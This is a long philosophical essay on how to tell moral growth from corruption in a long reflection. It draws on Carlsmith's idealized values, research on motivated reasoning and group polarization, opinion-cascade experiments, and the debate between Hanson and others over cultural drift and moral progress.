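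In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This shows that people can make such comparisons and accept the results, but not that they are right about which values are wiser, since people in the same society may all have missed the same thing. The same exercise among the free citizens of Aristotle's Athens might not have counted much against slavery.

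Taylor's test gives the right answer about Gandhi, because the pills don't correct any mistake in his pacifism. It also works for some of Carlsmith's more ordinary examples. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would reject that passion if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She is mistaken about herself and would recognize the mistake if she learned of it.

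The novel is a harder case, because each side can accuse the other of leaving something out. The new egoist says that she used to overlook the importance of her own life, and her altruist friends say that she now overlooks the importance of everybody else's. She replies that she still knows other people suffer, but has concluded that their suffering gives her no reason to help. Leaving out something that doesn't matter is not a fault in a view, so to apply the test here we would first have to decide whether other people's suffering matters. The machine's users can likewise claim that they used to leave out the best experience there is.

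Anton's case was easy partly because he was wrong about a fact. If he had known that the people over the mountain grieve and hadn't cared, his change would look more like the altruist's in reverse. We could still say that he had failed to appreciate what their grief meant. That seems true, but the novel's admirers say the same of readers who have not yet understood the novel.

### Tracking moral truth

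Moral realists can say that growth brings a person's values closer to the moral truth, for reasons connected with its being true, and that corruption takes them further away. Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch, in which the ideal judge of the time is the person whose judgments track the time. It doesn't matter whether she approves of her own methods, or whether her younger self would have.

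Unlike the others, this standard explains why it matters that Anton changed even though he was perfectly content before, and why a careful procedure that everyone endorses could still fail. It also explains what is wrong with Bob, who would have been just as persuasive if he had been mistaken.

How far reflection can be trusted then depends on the kind of realism. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes *internalist realism*, on which a person's idealized attitudes always converge on the moral truth, from *externalist realism*, on which a person might reflect perfectly and still be wrong. He used to think that people could act on their idealized values without settling which view is right, since reflection would be their best chance of finding the truth on either. He has since become more doubtful, partly because he no longer thinks that "just do your idealization procedure"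 describes one definite thing to do.

Truth is difficult to use as a test because nobody can look it up. We can check a clock against the sun or another clock, but to check whether the novel leads its readers towards the truth, we would need to know whether egoism is true, and the altruist was wondering about that when she started reading.

Watching where many people end up may not distinguish growth from corruption either. In the discussion of his thought experiment, Armstrong suggested that if a process leads people with very different values to a few end points, the process determines the outcome more than their values do. A commenter replied that such convergence might instead mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong then imagined ten trillion starting points that lead to a thousand end points, which he thought would count against moral realism and show that the process was flawed.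 Someone else couldn't see why, since most searches for the best solution have far more possible starting points than acceptable end points. The same pattern could come from a process that finds moral truths or from one that overwrites the values people started with.

### Combining the standards

The table shows how each standard treats the four cases and Gandhi's pills. "Growth" includes any change that the standard would allow as legitimate.

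| Standard | Anton's prejudice | Egoist novel | Bliss machine | Galaxy Joe | Gandhi's pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later self approves | Growth | Growth | Growth | Growth | Growth |
| The earlier self approves of the result | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption, unless Joe defers to him | Corruption |
| Each self approves the next small step | Growth, if gradual | Growth, if each chapter wins her over | Growth, if the doses are small | Growth, if the steps are small enough | Growth |
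| The influence depends on its content | Growth | Growth | Probably corruption | Depends on how he changed | Corruption, if similar pills could change any value |
| The history is free of manipulation and blocked reflection | Growth | Growth, if she chose to read it | Depends on whether users can still reflect | Depends on how he changed | Growth, if he can still reflect |
| The change corrects an error or omission | Growth | Disputed | Disputed | Present Joe cannot tell | Corruption |
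| The change tracks moral truth | Growth, if all people matter | Depends on whether egoism is true | Depends on whether bliss is the highest good | Unknown | Corruption, if murder is wrong |

Some of these standards work better together. We might reject a change if someone forced or tricked a person into it, if it stopped her from reflecting, or if the same influence could have given her any values. We might then count a remaining change as growth if the later self can point to a mistake that the earlier self would admit after a fair hearing. This gives the expected answers about Anton, about the kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values, and about Gandhi, who chose his pills freely but cannot name a mistake they corrected.

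The combination also suggests a test the altruist could apply to the novel. She could find the best book on the other side and ask what happens to people who read both, in either order. If they nearly always end up agreeing with whichever book they read last, they aren't gaining much insight from either. If they become egoists in both orders, she can rule out the explanation that they just adopt the view they read last. She would still have to consider whether egoism is the better view or the egoist's novel is just better written.

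The standards can't settle the case for her because they conflict, and her reason for giving one of them priority would also depend on her values. An altruist who especially fears manipulation will put the history of the change first, while one who fears being narrow-minded will give more weight to people who have read the book.

Present Joe has even less information to judge by. He could follow his enhanced self's reasoning for the first few steps, but eventually the explanations would involve concepts that his brain can't hold. Carlsmith imagines sending a civilization of ghostly copies of himself to explore on his behalf. He thinks he would trust them at first, then less as they became harder to understand, and that at some point the question of whether they had gone wrong would start to lose its meaning. Like Mara with her possible future selves, he would then have to decide for himself.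 When a friend worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self. A realist can't accept this as the whole answer, because if galaxy Joe's patterns of light really are worth more than the puppies, they are worth more whatever present Joe decides.

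## Motivated reasoning and social pressure among reflectors

Most tests for telling growth from corruption depend on someone judging reasons fairly. The earlier self has to admit a mistake when the later self explains it, and the altruist has to read both books fairly. People find this hardest when they want a particular answer, as they often do in ethics. A pig farmer, for example, would rather not learn that eating pigs is wrong.

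### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning influenced by a wish about its outcome. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

Kunda argues that people with directional goals accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish influences which memories and rules come to mind as they build that case. The pig farmer easily remembers his sows dozing in the sun but has to make an effort to remember the slaughterhouse. He feels objective because he doesn't realize that he would have remembered different things if he grew barley.

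Kunda and her colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The people who had learned to value introversion recalled more examples of their own introverted behavior, and recalled them faster. But wanting a trait changed people's opinion of themselves only within the limits of what they could remember. Extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

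The limits on motivated reasoning are looser when the question is vague. Kunda describes research by David Dunning and others, who found that people were most likely to rate themselves above average on traits with no fixed meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a definition. A pig farmer judging whether the work is "cruel", "fair" or "necessary" has at least as much room to choose a favorable meaning.

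More thought can then make an error worse. Suppose the farmer considers a series of arguments, each of which should multiply the odds that eating pigs is wrong by 1.1. Because he looks harder for flaws in arguments that threaten his living, he unknowingly divides the odds by 1.2 each time. If he and a fair judge both start at even odds, then after ten arguments the judge would think it 2.6 to 1 that eating pigs is wrong, and the farmer would think it 2.4 to 1 that it isn't. After 30 arguments, the judge would be at 17 to 1 and the farmer at 14 to 1 the other way. If each argument were strong enough to multiply the odds by 1.3, the farmer would also come to think that eating pigs is wrong, but more slowly than the judge.

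Giving people a reason to be accurate often reduces their bias. In one of the experiments Kunda reviews, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdict to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. But telling people they would have to justify it had no effect if they had already seen the evidence, even when they were still making up their minds. This is a problem for a society that decides to take moral questions seriously after centuries of taking in the evidence carelessly.

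Wanting to be accurate can also backfire when people use a bad method. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a stranger thought harder about irrelevant details and gave them more weight.

### Rationalization among philosophers

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, a person rationalizes when something that is poor evidence for a conclusion makes her favor it and then also biases her search for a justification. In their moral example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he has sold her wet ones before, and that everybody keeps such windfalls. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

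They suggest two questions for detecting rationalization. Would Dana have been about as confident without these justifications, because she would have found others or stopped trying to justify herself? And would the justifications have satisfied her if she hadn't wanted the money? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest that she was rationalizing, though neither answer is conclusive.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis see little reason to think that philosophers are less prone to motivated reasoning than other people. A long argument requires many small decisions about what seems plausible, whom to trust and which objections to pursue, and slight biases in these decisions can add up. Training helps people spot weak arguments, but it also helps them find respectable arguments for what they already want to believe.

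There is little direct evidence of motivated reasoning among philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists' behavior matched their moral opinions about as loosely as other professors' did. If ethicists were unusually good at fitting their principles to their habits, or their habits to their principles, the match should have been closer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also cite the finding that the order of cases changed which principles philosophers endorsed, but that finding failed to replicate in 2015.

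Their most uncomfortable example is Immanuel Kant, who argued that masturbation is in one respect worse than suicide, that women and servants should not vote, and that the law does not protect children born outside marriage from being killed. Nobody can know what led him to these views, but prejudice seems a more likely source than the arguments he gave.

Introspection is a poor remedy for motivated reasoning. People tend to think they are less biased than others, and someone who looks for bias in her own reasoning and finds none may become even more confident.

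A rationalization can also outlast the wish that produced it. Dana later sees Julio keep extra change at a café. She has nothing to gain, and reasons correctly that if it was all right for her, it is all right for him. Over centuries of reflection, most people would work from inherited premises. They could be impartial and careful and still build on a conclusion that somebody once found convenient.

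Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that people sometimes accept arguments they dislike. Peter Singer, for example, has persuaded some well-off philosophers that they ought to give away most of what they own. Stubborn advocates may also be useful to a community, because they give unpopular views the best defense. But they help only if people are biased in different directions. If everyone in a community keeps pigs, nobody has much reason to look for the flaw in an argument for eating pork. Rationalizers are also hard to correct, since they don't reveal their real reasons and will look for another argument when someone refutes the first.

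### Whether skilled reasoners polarize more

The best-known evidence that skill makes motivated reasoning worse comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013). Some of the study's 1,111 American participants saw figures from an imaginary trial of a cream for skin rashes. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among people who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, but the cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest of the four numbers.

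People who were good with numbers solved this problem more often. When other participants saw the same figures presented as data about crime in cities with and without bans on carrying concealed handguns in public, their answers split along political lines. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. Kahan and colleagues think that people rarely check a first impression they like, and that numerate people are better able to overturn one they dislike.

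Later studies support only part of this. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with a similar problem about immigration. Politics again influenced how people read the data, but there was no evidence that it did so more among the highly numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) used a large sample and also failed to reproduce the extra polarization. Being good with numbers evidently doesn't remove the bias, but the claim that it makes the bias worse now looks doubtful.

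### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith uses psychological research to argue that philosophers greatly overrate reflection. In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (2024), Ambardekar finds two arguments in Kornblith's book and replies to both.

One argument is that reflection is reliable only if people can tell why they hold their beliefs, and experiments suggest that they can't. Shoppers in one study preferred stockings on the right of a display, then said they had chosen them for the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar replies that people don't need to know where a belief came from to improve it. A detective who suspects the butler out of prejudice may never discover the prejudice, but he can recheck the evidence and see that it points to somebody else.

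Kornblith also argues that the detective probably won't see this. People usually scrutinize their beliefs in a way that leaves those beliefs intact, so reflection either changes nothing or makes them more confident without good reason. Ambardekar accepts for the sake of argument that this is true of people who reflect alone, but denies that it carries over to people who reflect together. People are good at finding fault with other people's arguments, even though they are bad at finding fault with their own. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking that an argument they had given earlier was someone else's, and more than half of those who fell for it rejected the argument.

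Discussion can also spread a correct answer. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people say 100 minutes. In a group, one person who sees that the answer is five minutes can show the others why.

It is less clear that this helps with ethics, where a person who has seen the truth may have no comparable way to show it. Ambardekar's moral examples are historical and mixed. Decades of argument helped turn the British public and Parliament against slavery, but debates in the US Congress did not prevent a civil war. Ambardekar thinks discussion works best among people who disagree moderately, and claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown it to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall. Ambardekar also concedes that discussion among like-minded people has its own distortion.

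### How discussion makes groups more extreme

*Group polarization* is a distortion in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other. If six villagers each think the valley should probably protect pigs, they are likely to think it definitely should after discussing it.

Psychologists have proposed two main causes. One is the pool of arguments available to the group. Suppose each of the six villagers knows two arguments for protecting pigs and one against. The arguments in favor are all different, but the argument against is the same for everyone. Each villager comes to the meeting with a balance of two to one and leaves with 12 to one. Becoming more confident might seem reasonable, since each has learned ten new arguments, but six pig farmers could have given arguments that these villagers would never have supplied.

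The other cause is social comparison. Each villager likes to think she is kinder to animals than most people. When she finds the others are just as kind, she has to take a stronger position to stay ahead of them, or at least to keep up. This can happen even if nobody offers an argument. The psychologist Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and found support for both causes, with larger effects from shared arguments.

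David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied the effect on real political questions in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and screened out those who didn't fit their city's reputation. Participants first gave their opinions privately, on a ten-point scale, about a treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. They then met in groups of about six from the same city and spent about 15 minutes on each question, trying to reach a shared answer. Afterwards, everyone gave a private opinion again.

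Average support for the treaty rose slightly in Boulder, from 9.2 to 9.4, and fell in Colorado Springs, from 5.1 to 3.0, widening the gap between the cities from 4.1 points to 6.4. The gap also widened on the other two questions, and opinions within the groups became more alike. People gave their final answers in private, so they were not just going along with the group in public.

James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) found the opposite at "America in One Room", a 2019 event that brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States fell from 79 percent to 40 percent. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some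 expensive proposals, such as giving every newborn child a government bond. Supporters of each party also came to feel more warmly towards supporters of the other. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

The two events differed in almost every way that might matter. Fishkin and colleagues mixed people with different politics, gave them balanced briefing papers, provided moderators, and let them question experts who disagreed with each other. All of this widened the pool of arguments. They never asked the groups to agree on an answer, which probably reduced the pressure on participants to keep up with the rest of their group. The Colorado groups had none of these features and much less time.

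In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) put some people in like-minded groups to discuss immigration, but gave them briefing materials, facilitators and rules for the discussion. Even in these groups, people who opposed immigration became more tolerant of it. Good information and procedure may therefore prevent polarization among people who already agree. But somebody has to write the briefing materials and decide what counts as balanced, and in a society where everyone shares a mistake, the materials would probably contain it too.

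Groups can become less polarized without becoming more accurate. If the Colorado Springs groups had been right about the treaty, they would have moved towards the truth as they became more extreme.

### Early movers in parallel worlds

In the valley that worked like Pólya's urn, the first few pupils largely decided which view would win, and people could have learned this only by comparing several valleys. The sociologist Michael Macy and colleagues set up something like those valleys for *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019).

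In two experiments with 4,581 participants in total, the researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to separate online "worlds" and asked whether they agreed with statements about unfamiliar issues on which the parties had no established positions. In two worlds, participants answered without any information about others' answers. In eight others, they could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far in that world.

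The parties disagreed much more in the worlds where people had this information, but which party took which side varied between worlds. In one world, Democrats favored using AI to spot online criminals, and in another, Republicans did.

The first participants in each world had few earlier answers to follow, so it was partly chance whether the first few Democrats liked a proposal more than the first few Republicans did. Once a small difference appeared, later participants tended to move towards their own party's side, which made the difference larger. The same position attracted opposite parties in different worlds, so the results can't be explained by some positions being catchier or better suited to one party's values.

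People inside any one of these worlds could easily have missed this. A Democrat whose party had come to oppose the software might have said she was worried about privacy. In a world where her party had come to support it, she might have said she was concerned for crime victims. Either reason would have sounded like a principle that Democrats have always held.

The participants had little at stake, and saw which party agreed but heard no arguments. Long-standing disputes, such as the one over abortion, may have deeper causes. But a society that reflected for thousands of years would keep facing questions on which nobody yet had a firm opinion, and the first few people to give one could have a lasting effect on the answers.

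### Morality as a status contest

Social comparison, party loyalty and the wish to think well of oneself all involve a person's standing among other people. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai argues that for most people, morality is largely about such standing. Dai thinks most people absorb their group's rules and gain status by following them and enforcing them on others, unlike moral philosophers, who suspect that they are confused about right and wrong and want to find out more. If so, giving everyone more time and better tools for thinking might only help them compete harder for status. Dai adds that people can't easily discuss the problem, because anyone who admits to holding a value for the sake of status loses status.

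In *Moral Grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke describe how people who join moral discussions in order to look morally respectable can distort public debate by trying to outdo one another. One person says that a politician should apologize, the next says that she should resign, and a third wants her prosecuted, each trying to show more concern for justice than the last. They may all sincerely believe what they say by the end. During China's Cultural Revolution, students could gain standing by denouncing their teachers, and those who did it half-heartedly risked becoming suspects themselves.

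The philosopher Neil Levy replies that signaling is a central function of moral talk, not a perversion of it. Quakers did well in business early in the industrial revolution partly because they trusted each other, since belonging to the Society of Friends was an honest signal that a person would keep to its ethical code. This is a good defense of signaling as a way to find reliable partners, but it gives less reason to expect signaling to improve the code, since people can show loyalty to a mistaken code just as well.

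Competition for status doesn't always lead people away from the truth. Tetlock's mock jurors were less biased when they expected to justify themselves to others, and scientists gain prestige by exposing each other's errors. Much depends on whether a community admires people for changing their minds or for never wavering. But what people admire is one of their values, so it could also change during the reflection.

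Reflectors might try to avoid these pressures by withdrawing from competition. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines someone reflecting in a comfortable retreat with every resource she could want and the outside world on pause. She would have nobody to impress and might think more carefully as a result. But Gloor suggests that competition may keep people from adopting values they could never bring themselves to act on in ordinary life. Without it, her values could become more extreme or depend more on her own quirks. Proposals to shield deliberation from competition would have to account for this risk.

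She would also lose the sense of urgency that makes many people commit to a cause. While the world is paused, there are no poor people to help and no factory farms to close. Gloor compares reflecting under these conditions to finally writing the novel one has always wanted to write. A woman who would have devoted her life to animals after seeing a slaughterhouse might see their suffering in the retreat as one interesting topic among many.

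Years of solitude could also make her lonely and bored, which Gloor thinks might affect her conclusions. She could invite other people to join her, but then she would have someone to impress again, and she might adopt the values of the people she loved because she loved them.

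## Value change across generations: drift, selection and progress

One group of people could stay in a comfortable retreat for a few decades, but the 10,000 years of debate that MacAskill pictured would span about 400 generations, unless technology kept the first reflectors alive. Almost all participants would have learned their values from people who had themselves learned them from others. Values could change as they were passed on, even if nobody was biased or competing for status.

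### Four causes of change

Suppose farmers in a valley once thought it shameful to sell an old plow ox for slaughter, and three centuries later nobody minds. This change could have several causes, and more than one could have contributed. One is imperfect transmission, if parents failed to teach the rule to all their children. Another is selection, if families who sold their old oxen grew richer and raised more children than families who fed theirs until the animals died. A third is adaptation to new technology, if tractors replaced oxen and nobody owed an animal for ten years of work anymore. The fourth is reasons, if somebody showed the farmers that the rule rested on a mistake.

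Imperfect transmission matters because small losses compound. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing a value on, and a family line that loses the value never regains it, the share of lines that still hold it after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37 percent after 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, and 2 percent after 400. For 90 percent of lines to keep the value for 400 generations, parents could fail to pass it on only about once in 3,800 attempts.

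Children usually learn from more than one adult, which helps preserve values. Suppose each child learns from three randomly chosen adults, each lesson goes wrong 1 percent of the time, and the child adopts whatever most of the lessons taught. If everyone holds the value at the start, about 99.97 percent of a large population will still hold it after any number of generations. But the same process would also preserve a mistaken belief. If nearly everyone believed that animals feel nothing, most children of the few families who had learned otherwise would adopt the majority view.

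Selection favors values that help their holders multiply or prosper. Suppose 1 percent of the valley belongs to a sect whose members raise 10 percent more children than other people, and all the children keep their parents' faith. The sect would be a majority after 49 generations, or about 1,200 years, whether or not its beliefs were true.

New technology can change how hard a value is to live by and what purpose it serves. Someone who condemned sex before marriage because it often left children without support had less reason to condemn it once reliable contraception became available. Her values drifted if she changed her mind only because the rule had become inconvenient, but not if she changed it because contraception had weakened her original reason.

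People disagree about how much of past moral change can be explained by good reasons. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called "reason, reflection, and empathy" the most important mechanisms for improving moral views. In his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values so far, and so doubted that it would in the future. If he is right, a long reflection would have to change values in a way that has rarely worked before.

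### How long values last

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that plow farming led people to believe women belong in the home. Plowing takes more upper-body strength than working the soil with a hoe, so men had an advantage in farming wherever people used plows, and women there worked more in the home. Boserup thought this division of labor had produced the belief. They found that it seems to have persisted after people left farming. In 2000, women's participation in the labor force averaged 51 percent across countries. It was 12 to 16 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plow than in countries where nobody's had, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for.

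Perhaps societies that already wanted women at home took up the plow more readily. To check, the researchers predicted plow use from whether the local soil and climate suited wheat and barley, which benefit much more from plowing, or sorghum and millet, and got consistent results. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who had grown up with the same laws and job markets. Those with plow-using ancestors still held less equal views about gender, so families had probably passed on some of the belief.

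*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) reports that local antisemitism in Germany persisted for almost 600 years. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many towns accused their Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Across 325 towns, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in those that had carried out these pogroms, and the Nazi Party's 1928 vote share there was 1.5 times as high. Plays, church carvings and festivals may have kept the hatred alive even where hardly any Jews lived. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968. Antisemitism persisted less in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

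Despite the sixfold difference, knowing what a town did in 1349 would only slightly improve a guess about what it did in the 1920s. About 20 of the towns saw attacks in that decade, and more than nine in ten of the towns with a medieval pogrom had none. The correlation between the two kinds of violence was 0.17.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly raised a more general problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighboring towns are not a hundred independent observations. Kelly generated unrelated maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values, and showed that the usual statistical tests often find a strong relationship between two such maps. In most of the 27 published studies of persistence that Kelly then examined, noise of this kind often explained the modern outcome better than the historical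 cause did.

This criticism seems more serious for the plow finding than for the German one. Nearly all Europeans have plow-using ancestors and few people in sub-Saharan Africa do, so comparing countries partly means comparing continents. However, Alesina and colleagues found similar patterns within continents and within countries. Voigtländer and Voth could compare German towns with others nearby.

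Even if both findings are sound, they concern differences between places, and such differences can persist while everyone's values change. Most Western Europeans descend from plow users, yet their views about working women have changed greatly since the 1960s. The World Values Survey, which has covered dozens of countries since 1981, records other broad changes. As Moorhouse and MacAskill summarize in their Forethought essay, people tend to become more secular as their countries industrialize, and to care less about survival and more about self-expression as their economies come to depend on knowledge. These changes look like adaptations to new technology.

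But in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev found that national values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Some differences may be very old. In *Cultural Evolution* (2026), Galor, Klemp and Wainstock trace part of the differences between today's cultures to how diverse their prehistoric ancestors were, and argue that the effect has persisted despite adaptation to shared surroundings.

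### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson believes modern values are getting worse at helping the societies that hold them survive. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which leaves the road if the driver sees and steers too slowly for the car's speed and the road's bends. He thinks selection keeps cultures viable if there are many of them and the ones that go wrong die out, but only if neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast for selection to keep up.

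Hanson argues that the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and when war, famine or disease destroyed one that had gone wrong, its neighbors took its place. Since then, peasant cultures have merged into national ones, and national elites into a single world culture. Cultures rarely die now, because people are rich, healthy and mostly at peace. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson thinks technology and business practices still evolve well, since one firm can try something new without waiting for everyone else. It is much harder to try new norms about family or status alone, so he expects those norms to go wrong.

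He uses "drift" to mean both random changes and predictable ones, such as a return to the laziness and short-sightedness that earlier cultures had trained out of people.

Hanson's main example is falling fertility. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would dominate the world within a few centuries. Hanson says these groups double about every 20 years. At that rate, the descendants of the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. But a group that large could no longer rely on a surrounding society for markets, medicine and defense, so its growth might slow long before then.

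Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) develops his claim that people are returning to the ways of hunter-gatherers. He thinks small foraging bands were egalitarian and settled their problems by talking, that farming suppressed these habits, and that they come back when people feel rich and safe. To test this, he asked three language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 89 percent in the last century moved towards a forager style, compared with 37 percent between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and they may have picked ones that writers already describe in egalitarian terms. It also concerns only the direction of change, and a return to forager values could be good for people.

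Another of Hanson's essays, *Our Eight Great Contests*, blames a difference in speed. He argues that competition between big firms drives progress much faster than norms can adapt, yet people let moral norms win whenever the two openly conflict. He expects that even AI able to replace people in most jobs would have the same problem.

Critics have challenged parts of this theory. One reader of that essay replied that nothing close to a world monoculture exists, since nationalism is resurgent and rival civilizations are heading for conflict. Jackson and Medvedev's survey results also count against a monoculture, although they cover whole populations and Hanson is mainly thinking of elites. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, agrees that culture is losing variety but thinks this is because selection has become *stronger*. Tan argues that modern technology rewards whatever scores best on proxies,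 simple measures that stand in for what people really want, and so makes everything from pop music to academic work more formulaic. The two claims are compatible, because songs may compete harder than ever for listeners even if almost nothing tests whether a society's norms will allow it to last.

Falling fertility may also have a simpler explanation. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes the decline to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. If so, people could have fewer children than their grandparents did without valuing children any less. Hanson might answer that strong selection would have produced norms that kept families large despite the cost, like those of the Amish. One test of the two explanations would be to make third children much cheaper and see whether birth rates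 recovered while norms stayed the same.

A deeper objection is that values can help people multiply without being good. In passages quoted in Hanson's review, MacAskill denies that higher fertility or faster growth makes a society morally superior. Hanson answers people who don't care whether their behavior is adaptive by arguing that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs to have some. This is a good reason to treat survival as a requirement, but not to prefer whichever values spread fastest. A society that reflects for 10,000 years has to raise about 400 generations, but each generation only has to replace the last.

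### When change counts as progress

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree with Hanson that safety and wealth change people's morals, but they mostly welcome the result. Their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) focuses on the growth of *inclusivity*, meaning that people recognize the moral standing of more and more others, such as foreigners, enslaved people and animals. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution left people with a flexible moral capacity. Signs of disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders make people restrict their concern to their own group. When those threats recede, people can examine their norms and extend their concern to those they had excluded for no good reason. Buchanan and Powell therefore reject some writers' claim that human nature sets narrow limits to inclusivity because morality evolved to help groups compete.

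On this theory, safety makes progress possible but doesn't guarantee it, and progress can be reversed quickly. A politician who persuades voters that immigrants carry disease may revive the old response even if the claim is false. Buchanan and Powell differ from Hanson partly because they ask whether a culture treats people justly, while he asks whether it can survive. If inclusive societies eventually died out, Buchanan and Powell could regret it and still think those societies had been right to include more people.

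In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology that early humans developed because they cared about each other too little to live together peacefully. On his account, a change is progressive if it helps ethics serve this purpose better, just as a new treatment can improve medicine without bringing it closer to a final form. This account doesn't need to say what the moral truth is. But a caste system might also keep the peace, if the people at the bottom learned to accept their place. Kitcher's later book *Moral Progress* (2021) puts more weight on method. He argues that people should look for the complaints of those whom existing arrangements harm or ignore, and discuss them with everyone affected, using the best available information and trying to find an answer that all can live with.

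Elizabeth Anderson's study of British abolition, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), explains why good arguments might not be enough. Powerful people reason badly about arrangements that benefit them, and the people best placed to correct them aren't listened to. Critics had attacked slavery for generations before Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and, in 1833, passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire. Anderson emphasizes actions as well as arguments. Campaigners organized mass petitions and boycotts of sugar from slave plantations. Enslaved people rebelled, which made it harder to believe that they were content or had no claims of their own. Emancipation then tested the predictions of disaster that slavery's defenders had made.

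With Anderson's approach, we can recognize progress without first knowing the moral truth by asking whether a change came from a process that corrects a known bias. The approach also weakens Hanson's argument against deliberation. Expert discussion may have done little to end slavery, but petitions and revolts can give people reasons too. However, mass movements have also spread terrible ideas, so protest by itself proves little. In the British case, powerful people had to answer claims they had previously been able to ignore.

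### Whether every age approves of itself

Almost any history can look like progress to the people at the end of it. If a society's values had changed at random, its members would still tend to think their grandparents were wiser than their remote ancestors, because they would share more values with their grandparents. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar point to argue against confidence in modern values. Modern people were shaped by the process that led to those values, so their approval of the result is hardly surprising and amounts to self-ratification by a whole civilization.

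Three possible explanations of the spread of liberal values don't depend on those values being right. The spread may have been a single wave that could easily not have happened, for example if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may do better economically under modern conditions. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect progress to continue, particularly if technology changes conditions again.

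People may also overlook ways in which the world has become worse, partly because many are taboo to mention. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of well-being. A total utilitarian might condemn mass incarceration and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. They might even regard the trend toward small families as a disaster, since more than a billion people would now live in the United States if American women had kept having at least four children each.

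One reply is that people don't automatically approve of the trend that shaped their values. Many who celebrate the end of slavery are appalled by factory farming. Hanson grew up in modern culture, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he has lost his trust in it. Still, people who condemn part of a trend may be relying on other values that the same trend gave them.

A better reply is that some changes corrected what were mistakes even by the standards of the people who made them. Defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were content and unable to govern themselves. Anyone who listened to enslaved people at the time could have found out that these claims were false. This is Taylor's test again, and it helps less with a change such as the shift towards self-expression, which need not have corrected any factual mistake.

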